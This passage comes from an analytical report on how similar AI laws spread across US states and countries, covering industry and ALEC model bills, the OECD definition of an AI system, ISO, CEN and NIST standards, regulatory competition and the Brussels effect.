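On this evidence, the legislators openly coordinated their general approach, but the evidence that they agreed on a single text is much weaker. An investigator could test for a shared text by checking whether members' later bills were closer to the group's January 2025 draft models than non-members' bills were. *AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes the same spread as a bad idea passing from Colorado to other states, which would make it diffusion. Some states may have coordinated while others followed Colorado.

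These bills also differ from Workday's in their wording. Both families refer to a "consequential decision", but they set different standards for how much the software must contribute to it. Colorado's act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in the decision, which takes in far more software than Workday's "controlling factor". Connecticut's 2024 bill contained Workday's wording but fell below the threshold in the ACLU and Brown comparison, as one would expect if its drafter borrowed a few clauses from the company and took the rest from elsewhere.

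Colorado's act never took effect. After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, the legislature postponed and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Rodriguez was again among the sponsors, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new law drops the "high-risk" category. Instead, it requires disclosures and records and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

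SB 26-189 is due to apply from 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. A lawsuit and unfinished rules could complicate it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended. The state is still writing the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

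### ALEC's model act and the "right to compute"

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators to write model bills, which it publishes. It was one of the most successful sources in the 2019 investigation, with nearly 2,900 bills based on its models, more than 600 of which became law.

ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finalised in August 2024, has had less reach. Pham and colleagues found four matches, in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. Two dated from 2024, and most legislatures had finished that year's work by August, so those two may predate the model. Utah passed a law in March 2024 that created an AI office and a "learning laboratory" for testing rules, two ideas that ALEC also promotes in its model. If that law is the Utah match, ALEC probably copied Utah.

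The Right to Compute Act is a clearer example. It requires any government restriction on the private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which makes AI rules harder to defend in court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | New Hampshire legislators introduce a constitutional amendment on the subject, which dies a year later |
| April 2025 | Montana enacts the first right-to-compute law |
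| Summer 2025 | Ohio legislators introduce HB 392 |
| 11 August 2025 | ALEC adopts its model |
| 2026 | New Hampshire considers a new bill, HB 1124 |

The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* notes that ALEC's model "closely tracks Montana's structure", and R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the two texts essentially identical. Montana's law came first, so ALEC distributed a text that a state had already enacted. ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, then backed a New Hampshire bill, writing in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill "builds on the framework" of the model.

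Other links are less certain. The first New Hampshire proposal (dated from LegiScan's *NH CACR6*) came before both Montana's law and ALEC's model. Ohio's bill appeared around when ALEC was adopting its model, so the bill's drafters could have used Montana's law, an early version of the model, or both. R Street also lists South Dakota and South Carolina among the states considering such bills in 2026, but we can't tell from a list of states which text each one used.

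Pairing the new right with risk management for AI that controls critical infrastructure, as Montana did, is a good clue to a bill's source because few drafters would think of putting the two in the same bill. The phrases "narrowly tailored" and "compelling government interest" don't help, since American courts have used both for decades. The best clue would be any sentence that ALEC changed when it adapted Montana's law.

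Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's law, signed the multistate group's open letter four months before the law was enacted. Anyone who assumed that everyone on the group's membership list promoted Colorado-style rules would have badly misjudged his position.

### Expertise and interest

Companies and campaigners who write bills both argue that they know the technology better than most part-time legislators, and that similar laws are easier to follow. A Workday lobbyist told a hearing in Washington state that lawmakers "are not running for office thinking about AI". Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, said he had worked with other legislatures because companies would find it difficult to comply with conflicting rules. Americans already accept shared drafting in other areas of law. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, helped to write the commercial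 code that every state has adopted at least in part.

Industry isn't the only source of model bills. The Lawyers' Committee's civil-rights model matched more AI bills than Workday's did. The Communications Workers of America, a union, has its own model legislation on AI at work and warns readers against the "Workday Bills" (CWA, 2026).

But a drafter with expertise usually also has something to gain. Workday was facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring software while it promoted a narrow definition of which software the law should cover. A legislature with few staff may not notice what such a definition leaves out. An advocacy group's draft poses the same risk, since it may underestimate what a rule would cost. Disclosure helps because legislators who know where a clause came from can ask the other side about it.

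If one organisation placed the same clause in five states' bills, the similarity was coordinated, whether the clause is good or bad.

### Finding shared sources through citations

Governments that rewrite everything in their own words may still cite the source. Memon and colleagues looked for such citations in their November 2026 study of state guidance on AI in schools. They built a dictionary of known organisations, laws and frameworks, then searched the documents' 1,539 pages for links to them and mentions of their names. They found 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources.

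The Jaccard similarity of two states is the number of sources both cite divided by the number that either cites. The average across all pairs of states was 0.13. Two states with the typical 19 sources each would share about four. States in the same region were no more alike than states far apart, so copying between neighbours is a poor explanation for the overlap.

Only five sources appeared in at least half of the documents: two federal privacy laws, the US Department of Education, TeachAI, and ISTE, an educational technology organisation. A shared citation to a student privacy law is weak evidence of a link between documents, because any careful drafter would include it. A shared citation to TeachAI is more informative. The non-profits Code.org and Digital Promise, each cited by 16 states, co-wrote TeachAI's toolkit, so the three sources are not fully independent.

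A state can cite an organisation without using its text. Of the citations between states, 53 pointed readers to the other state's work, and only eight acknowledged taking something from it. Memon and colleagues therefore also compared the wording, and found that Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah had adapted it.

Among the 22 documents that named contributors, 21 cited a non-profit but only seven listed one as a contributor. Most states seem to have used the non-profits' material without involving their staff, which fits a common source better than direct drafting. But TeachAI published its toolkit for governments to use, so some coordination by an outside drafter is likely too. TeachAI's records of which states it approached would show how much coordination there was.

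Bills rarely contain citations, but committee reports, staff analyses and written testimony often do. An investigator can apply the same method to these documents, giving most weight to obscure sources that only a few legislatures cite.

### Naming the source

1. **Find the earliest dated text.** Add published models and leaked drafts to the dated bills collected for comparing the wording, and note any evidence of earlier private circulation. Starting with ALEC's model instead of Montana's law would reverse the history of the right to compute.
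2. **Choose distinctive clauses and trace each one separately.** Leave out phrases from court decisions and federal statutes. Look for the features that divide one family of bills from another, such as "controlling" and "substantial", and expect some bills to belong to both.
3. **Ask the sponsors.** Useful questions are who sent the text, when, in what form, and what the sponsor changed. Put them to the sponsors of failed bills as well, and to the supposed drafter. A sponsor who names a source against interest, as when a legislator admits that a company supplied a clause, is more credible than one who claims sole authorship.
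4. **Check lobbying records.** These can show that a company had a paid lobbyist in the state before the bill appeared, and sometimes which bills the lobbyist worked on. They seldom include the drafts. A blank record is also weak evidence of no contact, because a legislator can receive the text from a colleague in another state or at a conference.

If the steps point to different sources, the investigator should name a source for each clause that can be traced and leave the rest unattributed. In the Workday case, the investigator would credit the company with contributing to California's bill, record that it sent its model to Connecticut's sponsor, and describe Rhode Island's bill only as related to the same text.

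## Standards bodies and international organisations as common sources

Some shared sources are easy to identify because governments negotiate a definition or technical standard through an international body, publish it, and then write it into their own laws. These laws are openly meant to resemble one another, but it can still be hard to tell how much the governments agreed to adopt and how much they later copied by choice.

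### One definition in many laws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a definition of an AI system in May 2019 as part of its AI principles. Its members approved a revised version in November 2023, and the OECD published an explanation of the changes. It replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because a system like ChatGPT acquires some objectives in training that nobody programmed. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because virtual environments are also real.

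Because of these changes, a law's wording can show which version its drafters used.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs, in order | Environments | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual" | not mentioned |
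| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | systems "vary in their levels" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | systems "vary in their levels" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | "designed to operate with varying levels" |
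| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | content, decisions, predictions, recommendations | "physical or virtual" | not mentioned |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, follows the OECD's 2023 text almost word for word. The convention's explanatory report names that text as the source and gives international cooperation as a reason for using it.

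The EU's definition is harder to trace. The OECD said that it wanted its update to foster alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan, and Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* said the wording was expected to pass from the OECD to the EU. But earlier EU drafts suggest that wording also passed the other way. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 used the OECD's "human-defined objectives" and already listed "content" among the outputs, more than two years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before OECD members approved those phrases. Twenty-two EU countries belong to the OECD, and their officials could have carried wording from one set of talks to the other, so we can't tell from publication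 dates where it originated.

The final AI Act also includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had deleted because readers might think a single system's autonomy changed over time. A drafter working only from the OECD's 2023 text would have been unlikely to reinvent that phrase. The EU's negotiators got it from the draft by the Parliament, which had taken it from the OECD's 2019 definition or something based on it.

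When two laws depart from a common source in the same ways, they may also be linked to each other. Colorado's drafters left autonomy out of the OECD's definition of an AI system, put the outputs in alphabetical order and changed "the input it receives" to "the inputs the system receives". The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 has all three changes. Alphabetical order is weak evidence on its own, but the combination makes it unlikely that the Texas drafters started from the OECD's text. They probably used Colorado's act or a related bill, such as Connecticut's SB 2, which has nearly the same wording. The sponsors of all three measures sat on the steering committee of the multistate group, which could explain the borrowing, but the Texas drafters could also have found Colorado's act on their own because it was public.

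Sharing the OECD definition of an AI system is very weak evidence of a joint plan. OECD members coordinated on vocabulary and general principles, but they never promised to legislate the definition. The OECD (2024) said the definition's purpose was to set out what counts as an AI system under its recommendation, which is not legally binding. The duties that each law attaches to the definition need a separate explanation.

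### How technical standards enter the law

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or documenting its risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. One of the committee's best-known standards, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

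Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC let the European bodies adopt international standards or vote on them in parallel. The national members of CEN and CENELEC must publish each European standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard, so one European decision produces identical national standards in 34 countries.

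Some European standards also have legal effect. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how this happens:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law.
2. Experts in JTC 21 draft it. National bodies vote on it, and outsiders can comment during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and the original request.
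4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The Commission doesn't accept international standards automatically. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system, citing "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of ‘risk’". ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. A country that relies on ISO/IEC 42001 and one that relies on EN 18286 will both appear to require an "AI management system", but companies will have to manage different kinds of risk in each.

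World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also encourage governments to use the same standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It can decline to use a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a government follows the standard for an aim such as safety, other members must presume that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

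Governments can lose trade disputes for departing from international standards. In 2002 Peru won a dispute against a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific". The World Trade Organization agreement applied in that case covers goods, however, and it is unsettled whether it applies to AI software supplied as an online service.

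The agreement also requires governments to notify the WTO of draft technical regulations that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and other members can comment. The EU notified its AI Act proposal in 2021. Investigators can use a notification to establish a date by which every other member could have read the draft, and the comments to see which members asked for changes.

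### The NIST framework in state law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI. State legislators then gave it legal weight:

- **Colorado.** The 2024 AI act, since replaced, required companies that used high-risk systems to have a risk management programme, and made NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 benchmarks for whether it was reasonable. A company that found and fixed its own violation could also use compliance with either as part of a legal defence.
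- **Texas.** The 2025 act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.
- **Montana.** The risk management policy that the right-to-compute law requires for critical infrastructure has to consider NIST's framework, the ISO standard or an equivalent.

Colorado's legislators wanted to extend AI regulation and Montana's wanted to restrain it, yet both cited NIST's AI risk management framework. Legislatures with either aim can cite the framework to avoid having to define good risk management themselves, so a shared citation is weak evidence of shared aims.

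The exact document that a law names is a better clue. The Texas law names NIST's generative AI profile, which NIST published in July 2024, two months after Colorado's governor signed the AI act, so the Texas drafters can't have copied that reference from Colorado. California's general definition of AI, enacted in 2024, begins with "an engineered or machine-based system". The words "engineered or" come from NIST's framework and are in neither version of the OECD's definition. The same sentence has the OECD's "explicit or implicit objectives", so California's drafters probably combined the two definitions.

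All three state laws refer to the latest version of NIST's framework. If NIST revises it, the benchmark changes on the same day in every state that relies on it, without a vote. NIST could revise it for political as well as technical reasons. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Someone comparing states' rules after such a revision would see them change at the same time, even though only a federal agency had acted.

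### The late European standards

The Commission asked for standards for the AI Act in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

That October their technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" meant to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a draft could also skip the final formal vote if national bodies had approved it at the enquiry stage. For any standard that skips the final vote, the enquiry vote will be the last formal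 record of which countries agreed to the text.

CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the standards that the Commission requested, the quality management standard EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference. A week later, the Parliament's researchers wrote that the other requested standards were still in development.

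By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble lists the delayed standards and the late appointment of national authorities among its reasons.

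A preamble gives the reasons legislators were willing to state publicly, and business lobbying may also have contributed. But the missed deadlines are well documented and came before the proposal, so the stated reason is more than an excuse.

Colorado postponed its AI act in August 2025, less than three months before the Commission proposed the EU's delay. The two delays had at least partly different causes, although both affected rules for "high-risk" AI and could look coordinated, or like one government following the other. Missing standards can't explain Colorado's decision, because both frameworks named in its act had existed since 2023.

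### Who shapes the standards

Even when coordination is open, outsiders may not know who wrote a particular clause. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who claimed online to take part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 represented academia and think tanks, and 13 represented civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

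Large companies can join the national standards body of every country where they have a branch. An anonymous expert told the group about seeing people from seven countries make similar points and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case, in which an expert defended a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Seven national opinions may therefore be one company's opinion, which is an example of Galton's problem.

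The European Commission replied that standards need people with technical expertise and are used mainly by companies. It also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That seems to contradict both the campaigners' figures and the Commission's own statement two months earlier that industry was still the majority.

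The two counts may be closer than they look. If the questionnaire classed consultants as independents, counting the campaigners' sample the same way would also give a non-corporate majority, 89 of 143 people. Whether that's fair depends on who pays the consultants, which they don't have to disclose. The campaigners could find only people who advertise their committee work, and the questionnaire's results are behind a login.

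Other evidence also supports the defence. EU law reserves the main decisions on requested standards for national standards bodies. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer group ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. Using ISO/IEC 42001 would have been the simplest way to achieve this for quality management, but the Commission rejected it.

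Outsiders have few ways to check how much influence each participant had. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a "key principle" of standardisation, but the committee's code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else took part. The internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. According to the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. But two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

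Committee records can still answer several questions about a pair of similar rules. Membership shows that a country's experts could read a draft before the public did, and votes show whether its national body accepted the text. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, a member country had to publish the standard even if its own body had voted against it. But most national standards bodies are private associations and can't bind a parliament. If two legislatures make the same standard compulsory, the committee's votes explain the standard's content but not why both legislatures chose to impose it.

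### Similar forms for similar tasks

Official documents can also look alike when nobody has agreed on a standard. Many governments now publish registers of the AI systems they use. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) tested whether the resemblance between these registers looked like diffusion. They recorded which of 23 possible fields each of 16 national and international registers included, then measured the overlap between each pair with Jaccard similarity, which Memon and colleagues also used for school guidance.

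The average was 0.53. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, 15 gave the type of technology, and 14 gave a description and the system's current status. Any official asked to list a government's AI systems would probably include most of these fields. Das and Guha similarly say that shared fields may reflect similar administrative problems, common norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

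If governments had been copying the latest template, registers adopted at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs adopted further apart. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The registers also did not group clearly by region. But with only 16 registers, the test could easily have missed a modest amount of copying.

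The measure also gives a system's name as much weight as a field that hardly anyone includes. Rare fields should be more informative, but here they don't point to a single template either, because each one links a different pair of countries. Only France and the Netherlands recorded the legal basis for a system, only France and the United States recorded external evaluations, and only the Netherlands and the United States recorded risks.

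Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, at 0.85. To show that one had influenced the other, Das and Guha would want evidence of a relationship between them, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network. The officials who designed the two forms could probably say quickly whether they had used the same template.

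## Regulatory competition and the pull of large markets

Two governments can adopt similar rules even when their laws share no text and neither thinks highly of the other's law. They may be trying to attract the same companies, or their own companies may depend on the same foreign customers. This kind of competition can loosen rules or tighten them.

Regulatory competition loosens AI laws when companies can move abroad. If one country drops an expensive testing requirement for AI developers, a neighbour that wants to keep its own developers may drop its requirement too.

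Regulatory competition tightens rules when companies need access to a large market with strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), naming it after California's limits on car emissions. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell in California, and after that they had little to lose if other states adopted the same limits.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the pull of the European Union's market the "Brussels effect". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) explains that it takes two forms. In the company-practice (*de facto*) form, a company applies EU rules to its products everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. In the legislative (*de jure*) form, other governments use the EU's law as a template. Crum links the legislative form to the EU's reputation as a regulator, which makes it closer to emulation.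 It counts as competition only if a government matches the EU's rules to win or protect business.

### How two governments converge without a plan

In this invented example, governments A and B each choose strict or loose AI rules. Strict rules are worth 2 points to a government because they protect the public. The two countries also have 8 points of AI business between them, which they split equally if their rules match.

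If the rules differ, the split of business depends on what companies need. Companies that can move freely prefer the looser country, which gets 7 points while the stricter one gets 1. Companies that sell mainly to a large strict market prefer the stricter country, because products approved there need no second round of tests. In that case, the stricter country gets 5 points and the looser one gets 3. Each cell below gives A's total and then B's.

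| A's rules | B's rules | Companies can move freely | Companies need a large strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Strict | Loose | 3, 7 | 7, 3 |
| Loose | Strict | 7, 3 | 3, 7 |
| Loose | Loose | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

When companies can move freely, government A does better with loose rules whatever government B does (7 rather than 6 if B is strict, 4 rather than 3 if B is loose). B faces the same choice, so both loosen. When companies need the strict market, strict rules are always better, so both governments tighten. If the two legislatures vote in the same month, their laws may look like a pact even though neither has contacted the other.

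In the loosening case, both governments end up with 4 points, but both would have had 6 if they had agreed to stay strict. So if two governments loosen their rules at the same time and both end up worse off, that is some evidence against an agreement between them. It is not evidence against a campaign by companies, which may benefit from loose rules in both countries.

With these numbers, neither government's best choice depends on what the other does. Now suppose that the looser country gets only 5 points of business, because 2 points go to a third country. A then prefers to be strict if B is strict (6 against 5) and loose if B is loose (4 against 3). Each government now does best to match the other, whether the other loosens its rules or restores strict ones after an election.

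### What competition predicts

A government that is competing responds to the countries that could take its business, while one that is coordinating moves with the other members of a joint plan. The same country may be both a rival and a fellow member, so the cases that help distinguish competition from coordination are rivals outside the plan and members that are not rivals.

Competition also predicts that if the large market drops its strict rules, other governments will reverse theirs, because those that had matched the rules now gain by loosening them. A treaty or a campaign does not automatically lapse when the large market changes its rules. But legislatures are slow to repeal laws, so a year without reversals is little evidence against competition.

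Competing jurisdictions need to match the costs of each other's laws, but they don't need to copy the wording. If two laws impose similar burdens and also share an odd exemption, competition may explain the burdens but not the exemption.

### A test weighted by competitors

*The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004) is the best template for testing the first prediction. It covered up to 182 IMF members from 1967 to 1996 and examined three policies: free movement of capital, free payment for trade and debts, and a single exchange rate. It modelled moves towards liberal policies separately from moves back to restrictions, because competition could spread either.

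For each country and year, Simmons and Elkins calculated the policies of its rivals as a weighted average:

Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼyⱼ*

Here *yⱼ* is 1 if country *j* has the liberal policy and 0 if not, and *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight of *j* as a rival of country *i*. They measured rivalry for investment mainly by shared credit rating, reasoning that investors choose among countries of similar risk. Brazil, for example, competes with Argentina for capital more than the United States does. They calculated similar averages for export rivals, countries with the same main religion or language, and partners in trade agreements. They also controlled for currency crises, interest rates, growth, IMF lending, domestic politics and distance.

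Rivalry for capital had the strongest effect. When the share of a country's capital rivals with a liberal policy rose by ten percentage points, the country became 1.8 times as likely to free its capital movements and 2.1 times as likely to unify its exchange rate. In the model, almost 30 per cent of countries would have freed capital movements by the mid-1980s if half their rivals had, compared with under 5 per cent if none had. The results for export rivalry were weaker and less consistent. Borrowing from the IMF did not make liberalisation more likely, and neighbours had no independent influence once the model included the other links.

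Countries with the same credit rating have similar economies, so they might have liberalised separately for similar reasons. Simmons and Elkins acknowledge this objection and also tested a second measure of rivalry, based on education and infrastructure. The effects were in the same direction in all six models but were statistically significant only for freeing capital movements. Countries with a shared religion also followed one another in all six models, so competition wasn't the only channel.

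For AI laws, the weights could come from data on where investors build data centres. Suppose a country has three rivals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third loosen their rules. The country's exposure is the sum of their weights, 0.7. If competition is at work, it should loosen its own rules sooner than a similar country with an exposure of 0.1. Too few countries have general AI laws for a regression, but an investigator can still rank governments by exposure *before* checking which ones changed their rules.

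### National AI laws beside the EU's

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses such as social scoring, puts strict duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on the rest, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its stated purpose is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and rights.

| Law | Dates | Structure | Compared with the EU |
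|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed 26 December 2024; in force January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" AI, plus support for industry | Similar high-risk category, no banned uses |
| Japan, AI promotion act | Passed May 2025 | Promotion and planning, with voluntary guidelines for companies | Departs on almost everything |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | Signed November 2025; in force January 2026 | Risk levels and a list of banned uses | Close on the bans |
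| Vietnam, AI law | Passed December 2025; in force March 2026 | High, medium and low risk, plus support for industry | Similar use of risk levels |
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate 10 December 2024; still in the lower house in November 2026 | Risk levels and individual rights | Similar structure, with added payments for copyright |

Brazil's Senate and South Korea's National Assembly voted on their AI bills 16 days apart, months after the EU adopted its act. But Brazil's bill dates from 2023, and South Korea's act merged 19 bills introduced since May 2024, according to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a paper on a diabetes-prediction tool that also compares the Korean and European rules. The timing of the votes is therefore weak evidence of where either text came from.

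South Korea's "high-impact" category covers health care, education, finance and employment, much like the EU's high-risk category. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that foreign providers must also appoint a local representative. The EU imposes a similar duty, but South Korea had already imposed one on large foreign online companies in 2019, so that clause may not have come from the EU. Determining how much the act borrowed would require comparing the 19 original bills with the EU's drafts.

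Kazakhstan's law shows stronger evidence of EU influence, because it bans social scoring and manipulative techniques, two of the EU's distinctive prohibitions. Vietnam's risk levels are weaker evidence, since sorting products by risk is a common regulatory method. Brazil's bill ranks systems by their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), which resembles the EU's approach. The bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), but the EU's act requires no such payment.

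Japan has competed in the other direction. It said it wanted to become the world's most AI-friendly country, and its law has no fines. Its detailed expectations for companies are in guidelines from April 2024, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes as guidance rather than binding legislation. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) summarises the official case for Brazil's bill as legal certainty, protection of rights and innovation. Almost any government could give those reasons, so they don't help identify a source for the bill.

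Total trade figures could overstate the EU market's influence on AI law. The EU is Kazakhstan's largest trading partner, but most of that trade is oil. Few Kazakh companies sell AI systems in Europe, so the bans Kazakhstan borrowed from the EU look more like emulation than market pull. South Korean companies sell far more electronics and software in Europe and had more to gain from matching the EU, yet South Korea left the bans out.

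On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Vietnam still passed its law three weeks later, and South Korea's act took effect on schedule in January 2026. That neither country followed the EU's retreat counts slightly against market pull, though both governments were by then too far along to change course easily.

### The case against a Brussels effect in AI

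Before the EU had finished the AI Act, forecasters disagreed about how much it would influence regulation elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the act to produce both forms of the effect, while Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a moderate influence on international regulation.

The legislative record so far favours the sceptics. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the think tank CEPA, found few imitators among major economies and named Canada and Brazil as the closest. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when its parliament was prorogued, and Brazil's has not yet become law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* adds Chile to the imitators. Almada's *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* suggests that the list is short because the act depends on institutions that other countries lack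 and reflects compromises specific to EU politics. A country can copy the act's high-risk category, but without Europe's system of product standards it would lack much of what makes the category work.

For companies, the effect depends on whether they can afford to leave the EU market and whether they can cheaply make a separate European version of their product. A company can show a warning label only to European users, but training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. The effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how developers build a model than for rules about what users see.

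The most-cited evidence for the company-practice form comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures by almost 3,000 companies. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act had headquarters outside the EU, and that American companies were the largest group among these. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported that these companies had no legal obligation to follow the act, but the location of their headquarters doesn't establish that. The act binds providers anywhere in the world if their systems reach users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*. An American company that cites the act may therefore simply be reporting a law that applies to its European sales. It would be evidence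 of a Brussels effect if the same company also followed the act's rules where they don't apply, such as in Texas.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one chatbot company, France's Mistral, explicitly mentioned the EU's AI Act in its privacy documents, and only in a supplement. Providers generally still used terms from the EU's data protection law. But privacy policies are more likely to cover data protection than AI safety duties, so the scarcity of references to the AI Act is also weak evidence of how much it influences companies.

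Most of the act's strict duties also haven't had a chance to spread to other markets through company practice, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

### Why AI rules loosened in 2025 and 2026

According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, the EU's postponement became law in July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Colorado had delayed its AI act in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026. South Korea kept its starting date but suspended fines for at least a year. Governments on three continents eased AI rules within about a year.

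European politicians often cited competition as the reason for the changes. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) quotes the official language of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", though it considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Allison's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* attributes Europe's concessions to growing competition from the United States and China. The act's reach complicates this account, because a developer that moves to California must still comply if it sells in Europe. But the developer could keep a product out of Europe or invest elsewhere, and European companies that use AI would still bear costs that their rivals avoid.

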